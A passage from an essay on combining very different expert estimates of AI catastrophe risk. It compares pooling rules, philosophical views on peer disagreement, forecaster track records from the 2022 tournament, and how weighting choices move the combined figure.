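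The geometric mean does have an advantage in scoring. For each way of scoring forecasts, Neyman and Roughgarden identify the pooling rule that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random. For the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, that rule is the geometric mean. In the running example, it beats a random choice between the camps by 0.095 points whether or not the catastrophe happens. The arithmetic mean beats a random choice by 1.87 points if the catastrophe happens but by only 0.006 if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants a safe improvement on every question may prefer the geometric mean, but a minister deciding on precautions has other concerns.

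The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sevilla makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, where he would average the probabilities, and Mennen would rather model where the estimates came from than use any quick formula. In the running example, the debaters gave all-things-considered forecasts after hearing the other side, which favours the geometric mean. But their remaining disagreement was a difference in worldview, which favours averaging if only one worldview can be right. I find the case for averaging stronger, although the equal weights still need to be justified.

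### Estimates of exactly zero

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together, so a single estimate of 0%, which has odds of zero, makes the pooled estimate 0%. If LeCun's "effectively zero" means exactly zero, pooling it with Yampolskiy's 99% gives 0%, and adding a thousand more people at 99% wouldn't change the result. If the estimates include both 0% and 100%, the result is undefined.

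People who use the rule have to work around this. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts from the 2022 tournament, leaves out the zeros and therefore the most optimistic forecasters.

Another workaround is to replace each zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. With the concerned group at 20% and a skeptic at zero, replacing the zero with 1% gives 4.8%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 0.5%. The arithmetic mean is about 10% in both cases. Before using the geometric mean, it helps to know whether a forecaster who wrote 0% meant "impossible" or was only rounding.

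### A risk of 1.6% or 9.6%

The choice of rule changed the result sixfold in an essay written for a 2022 competition on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body. Its author asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the six answers. His headline figure was the geometric mean of odds across the simulations, about 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was about 9.6%.

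A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that 1.6% wouldn't give fair betting odds. His example has two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win $80 if both land heads and pay $20 otherwise, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of those chances is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average and you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, so you would expect to lose $11 and turn down a good bet.

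The objection is sound if the simulations represent ways the world might be. The essay's author replied that both means are only summaries and that he cared more about the spread, in which more than half of the simulations fell below 3%. But a funder deciding how much to spend needs the probability that gives the correct expected value for a bet. The commenter accepted pooling the experts' opinions on each step geometrically, as long as the final average over possible worlds was arithmetic.

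The simulations also mixed different people's answers, which treats a person's optimism about one step as unrelated to their optimism about the next. When the author instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the geometric mean rose to about 2.3% and the arithmetic mean to 17.3%.

### Tests on questions with known answers

The geometric mean of odds has performed well on ordinary questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää et al., 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its method, which averages log-odds and then makes the result more extreme, beat several widely used rules. Even without that last step, the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean and the median.

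A later test used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With all forecasters weighted equally, the Brier scores were 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. These differences are small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts improved each rule's score by more than switching between rules did.

Comparisons from the past two years, mostly of forecasts by AI systems, show even smaller differences between the rules. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean of ten forecasts and 0.1138 for the median, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters. The arithmetic mean came within 5% of the Brier score of the best single forecaster in the pair's group for 31% of the pairs, and the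 geometric mean of odds for 33%. Weights learned from past questions raised the arithmetic mean's share to 65%.

The median does better when there are outliers. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled thirty forecasts at a time from forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally beat the mean. In an example from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), four runs of an AI forecaster give about 95% and a fifth fails. The one bad forecast lowers the arithmetic mean by about nine percentage points and the geometric mean by about four.

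None of this helps much in choosing a rule for combining 0.12% and 20%. The Metaculus test only covered forecasts between 1% and 99%, so the skeptics' estimate falls below its range. A rule that works well for hundreds of elections and treaties could also do badly on extinction, where forecasters have never had an outcome to learn from.

### Making the pooled figure more extreme

Forecasters sometimes push a pooled probability further from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for doing this. The first is that someone whose true estimate is near 0% has little room to err downward and a lot of room to err upward, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The second is that forecasters know different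 things. Each stays cautious because of what they don't know, and an average of cautious forecasts is still cautious, even if the group together knows enough to be confident.

The results are mixed. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, adjusted the individual forecasts to correct systematic errors before averaging their log-odds, and got a Brier score 26.7% better than simple averaging did. A version that also allowed for differences between forecasters scored 28.2% better. But on the 847 Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power 2.5 slightly worsened the unweighted Brier score, from 0.130 to 0.131. Researchers often choose the power after seeing the outcomes, so it may not work on new questions.

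Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tried to avoid this by taking the power from a theoretical result of Neyman and Roughgarden, which gives about 1.73 for large groups. On 899 Metaculus questions, this improved the unweighted Brier score from 0.130 to 0.126. Pushing forecasts away from 36% instead of 50% improved it further, to 0.120, but 36% was the share of those questions that had resolved "yes", which he knew only in hindsight. Neyman himself cautioned that the best power is ultimately an empirical question.

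For AI risk, the starting point for extremizing matters more than the power. With a power of 1.5, pushing the geometric figure of 1.7% away from 50% lowers it to 0.23%, while pushing it away from a baseline of 0.1% raises it to 6.7%. Someone might choose that baseline because extinctions of dominant species are rare. Mennen pointed out in reply to Sevilla that extremizing away from even odds shouldn't work well when the forecasters' common prior is far from even. Metaculus has a record of resolved questions from which to estimate a baseline, but no such record exists for human extinction.

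## Deciding how much weight each estimate deserves

Averaging 0.12% and 20% to get 10.06% gives each camp a weight of one half. The best argument for doing this comes from the equal weight view in the philosophy of disagreement, according to which people who are equally well informed and equally reliable should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own.

### Equal weight for equals

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43, and your friend gets $45. You have both done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is more tired or more confident than usual. Christensen concludes that you should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely. He doesn't conclude that everyone owes $44, which neither of you got. He also thinks that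 a weather forecaster who gives rain a 55% chance should lower her estimate if a colleague with the same data and an equally good record says 45%.

Elga (2006) defends the view in *Reflection and Disagreement* with the example of a horse race. You and a friend consider yourselves equally good judges, but after a close finish you each believe a different horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After a long series of such disagreements, you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, without checking any of the results. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% confident.

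Both arguments start from a reason to think the two people are equally reliable. The argument to moderation lacks that premise and requires only that two positions differ. If your friend had been wrong in nine of your last ten disagreements about the bill, her answer of $45 would deserve a credence of about 10%, even though your answers would still be $2 apart.

Equals in Elga's sense are also rare in disputes about big questions. You count someone as your equal on a question if, before thinking it through, you expect that, if you disagreed, you would each be equally likely to be mistaken. His example is Ann and Beth, who are political opposites and disagree about abortion. Ann considers Beth intelligent and well informed, but thinks she is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion either. Similarly, the AI camps disagree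 about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust arguments with many steps, which gives each camp a reason to distrust the other's estimate.

A minister who has no reason to favour either camp might give their estimates equal weight. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't mean she has evidence that the camps are equally reliable. If she knows nothing about them, one good piece of evidence should change her weights a lot.

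Equal weight also may not mean taking the midpoint. Elga denies that his view generally calls for simple averaging, and Jehle and Fitelson argue in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) that several obvious ways of turning the view into a formula don't work.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it ignores the quality of the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one becomes 80% confident of a hypothesis while the other becomes 20% confident. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But if the evidence supports 20%, the person who read it correctly has to move as far as the person who misread it. Kelly also imagines two people who become 70% and 90% confident when their evidence supports only 30%. They compare notes and settle on 80%, which is reasonable under the equal weight view even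 though neither had a good reason to be confident in the first place.

Kelly thinks people must take disagreement into account. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less confident if one colleague after another rejects it, but the proof is still strong evidence, and she should weigh it alongside their opinions. Kelly accepts that an outsider may split the difference if all she knows is that two equally well-informed people gave estimates of 20% and 80%. A minister who has seen only the camps' numbers could justify doing the same if she knew that the camps were equally well informed. Someone who has read their arguments doesn't have this justification and should weight the estimates partly by the quality of the arguments.

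### How far to trust your own judgment

The problem with Kelly's advice is that people who misjudge an argument usually think they have judged it well. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, therefore argues that you should almost always give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing else should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed like this about 10,000 trees, Lewis expects the outsider would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by favouring either. Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so he would count them twice if he used them again to stay above 60%.

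Lewis gives more weight to people who know more, and compares a layperson who disagrees with experts to a sundial next to an atomic clock. To anyone who dismisses experts as biased, he asks, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same political biases as the professionals and know less economics. Where the experts themselves disagree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. His method weights everyone's opinion by their expertise, so it doesn't favour the midpoint between the two most extreme opinions.

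Yudkowsky thinks this kind of modesty throws away information. A modest person sets aside most of what they know about their own reasoning and other people's, because cranks also think they reason well. He argues that by that standard, the first superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since many patients have believed they were far more intelligent than any human. He also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most people do. If they make an exception there, they are using their own judgment about when to defer.

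Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, because most believers didn't form their belief independently and better-informed people tend to be atheists. Even with this answer, Yudkowsky's objection still partly holds, since somebody has to judge who is well informed and who is independent. Lewis concedes that in messy cases, making that judgment begins to look like judging the original question.

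Yudkowsky defers to particular people when he has evidence that he should. He once spent about two months helping to write a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against it and wanted to improvise a lesson to see what happened. The script failed, and he became more hesitant to disagree with her.

The two men therefore agree that evidence of reliability should change the weights, but disagree about how often people can tell that they know better than the experts. Lewis thinks that even good contrarians are wrong more often than right. When a commenter cited the strong record of Yudkowsky's circle, Lewis replied that he saw one big win, on AI, and little else. Someone weighing estimates of AI risk might reasonably care most about the win on AI, but people can be right to take a danger seriously before others do and still be wrong about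 its probability.

### What the error formula guarantees

There is also a statistical argument for averaging, which doesn't require anyone to judge who is reliable. It uses a formula that *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

To derive it, call a forecast p, the average forecast m and the outcome y. Each error, p − y, is the sum of p − m and m − y, so its square is:

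(p − y)² = (p − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(p − m)(m − y)

When we average this over all the forecasters, the last term disappears because the distances from the average, p − m, add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the formula.

A variance can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than a randomly chosen forecast does on average. These are the Brier scores for the running example.

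| Outcome | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned group (20%) | Average of the two scores | Midpoint (10.06%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0101 |
| Catastrophe | 0.9976 | 0.6400 | 0.8188 | 0.8089 |

In both rows, the midpoint beats a random choice by 0.0099, the variance of the two forecasts, but loses to the better camp. It always loses to the better forecast on a single yes-or-no question, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and one of the two forecasts is closer to it than the midpoint is. An average can beat every individual only over many questions, when different people do best on different ones.

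In *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, Yudkowsky objects to using the formula as an argument for modesty. The guarantee does depend on how we score errors. If we scored by the square root of the error, where lower is better, and no catastrophe happened, the midpoint would score 0.317 and a random choice would average 0.241, so averaging would be worse. But the square-root score isn't a good way to score probabilities, because it rewards forecasters for rounding their honest estimates to 0% or 100%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds for the logarithmic score, which rewards honesty.

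A more serious problem is that the guarantee doesn't favour equal weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same formula for any set of weights. An average that gives the skeptics 80% of the weight is never worse than the expected result of picking their estimate with 80% probability and the other side's with 20%. The formula supports 20–80 and 50–50 just as well, so the choice of weights has to come from evidence about the forecasters.

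### What the forecasters' records show

Some of this evidence comes from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%.

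The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is about 0.955 and the experts' is about 0.835. The midpoint, 5.45%, scores 0.894, which is only 0.001 better than the average of the two scores and clearly worse than the experts'. Both groups erred in the same direction, which averaging can't correct.

Any forecast below 100% looks too low once the event has happened, so a single question can't show that forecasters are biased. But the groups also underestimated AI on three tests of language models. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. This is better evidence of a shared bias, but the four results aren't independent, because faster general progress in AI than the groups expected could explain all of them.

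The Olympiad result is a poor basis for setting the weights on its own. Suppose a minister starts at 50–50 and assumes that one group had the right probability for the Olympiad. The experts thought the result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, so her weights should move to about 79–21 in the experts' favour. But events with a probability of 2.3% do happen about once in 43 times, and people talk about this question because the result was surprising. She would have favoured the superforecasters if she had used the carbon capture question instead. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

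Across all the resolved questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This is good evidence for combining many people's opinions, but weaker evidence for taking the midpoint of two camps whose members FRI chose because they disagreed.

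Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This gives some support to the skeptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. But on the questions about AI, the subject the two camps disagree about, progress was faster than either group expected.

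Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk, so we can't use their records to decide which camp deserves more weight. This doesn't prove that the camps are equally reliable, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill and could hide a real relationship.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to forecasting extinction. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are much tidier than real-world problems. A typical one asks whether a country will enter a recession within a year. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence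 exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### How many independent opinions there are

If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as you independently get the same answer to a sum, and yours is different, you are almost certainly wrong. You have much less reason to doubt your answer if 98 of them copied the other one. Similarly, a long list of people who give similar estimates of AI risk may contain only a few independent opinions.

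Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, presents a formula that shows how much this matters. For n forecasters:

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n

The bias is the error the forecasters share, the variance is how much each person's errors scatter, and the covariance is how far their errors move together. Adding more people shrinks the variance term towards zero, but it leaves the bias unchanged and slightly increases the covariance term.

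Suppose 11 forecasters have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. Their average has the same scatter as the average of about 1.8 independent forecasters, which is 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5). Even a million such forecasters would be equivalent to only about 2 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for estimates of AI risk, but there are reasons to expect it to be high in both camps.

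Many people in the concerned camp have read the same books and essays, work for a small number of organisations and know each other socially. A good argument may have persuaded them, but the twentieth person it persuades adds little evidence beyond the first. Leaving a social circle can also be hard, so people who come to doubt its central belief may keep quiet or drift away.

The skeptics have the same problem. Nine of the 11 in the 2023 debate were superforecasters, who often start from how frequently similar things have happened before. If that approach works poorly for a technology without close precedents, it could mislead all nine. The debate may also have made opinions within each group less independent, since everyone read the same material.

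When people defer to each other, averaging their estimates can give some opinions extra weight. In an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Adam's own view is 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie would each say 40% on their own. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that instead, the average becomes 60% and Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. The same problem arises if someone averages safety researchers' estimate of 20% for AI risk with that of an analyst who says 5% mainly because of theirs. Lewis suggests that people keep their own impression separate from the view they hold after considering everyone else's, and he thinks the first is usually more helpful to publish.

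The number of people on each side is therefore a poor guide to the weights. In the running example it is no guide, because FRI chose to recruit 11 people for each group.

### Three sets of weights

If the skeptics get a weight of w, the arithmetic mean is w × 0.12% + (1 − w) × 20%. The table shows three values of w and the Brier scores that would result.

| Skeptics / concerned group | Combined estimate | Score if no catastrophe | Score if catastrophe |
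|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 4.1% | 0.002 | 0.920 |
| 50 / 50 | 10.06% | 0.010 | 0.809 |
| 20 / 80 | 16.0% | 0.026 | 0.705 |

Someone who chooses 80–20 might argue that predictions of sudden, unprecedented change usually fail, and that simple forecasts of continuity did well in the XPT. They would have to explain why this record applies to AI, where both groups of forecasters expected too little change.

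The surprises about AI progress are the obvious reason to choose a 20–80 weighting, but people who foresee that AI will become capable quickly don't necessarily know whether it will kill everyone. Although the skeptics in the 2023 debate also expected very capable AI by 2100, their median risk estimate was still 0.12%.

Equal weights need a reason too, and the best one available is that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the XPT, and the more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either side's view of long-range risk. But the XPT's experts included specialists in climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so their record can't simply be credited to the concerned group. I think this makes 50–50 a sensible but weak starting point, which a good argument about AI itself should be able to shift. Moving ten points of weight from the skeptics to the concerned group adds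 about two percentage points to the estimate, so the decimal places in 10.06% aren't justified.
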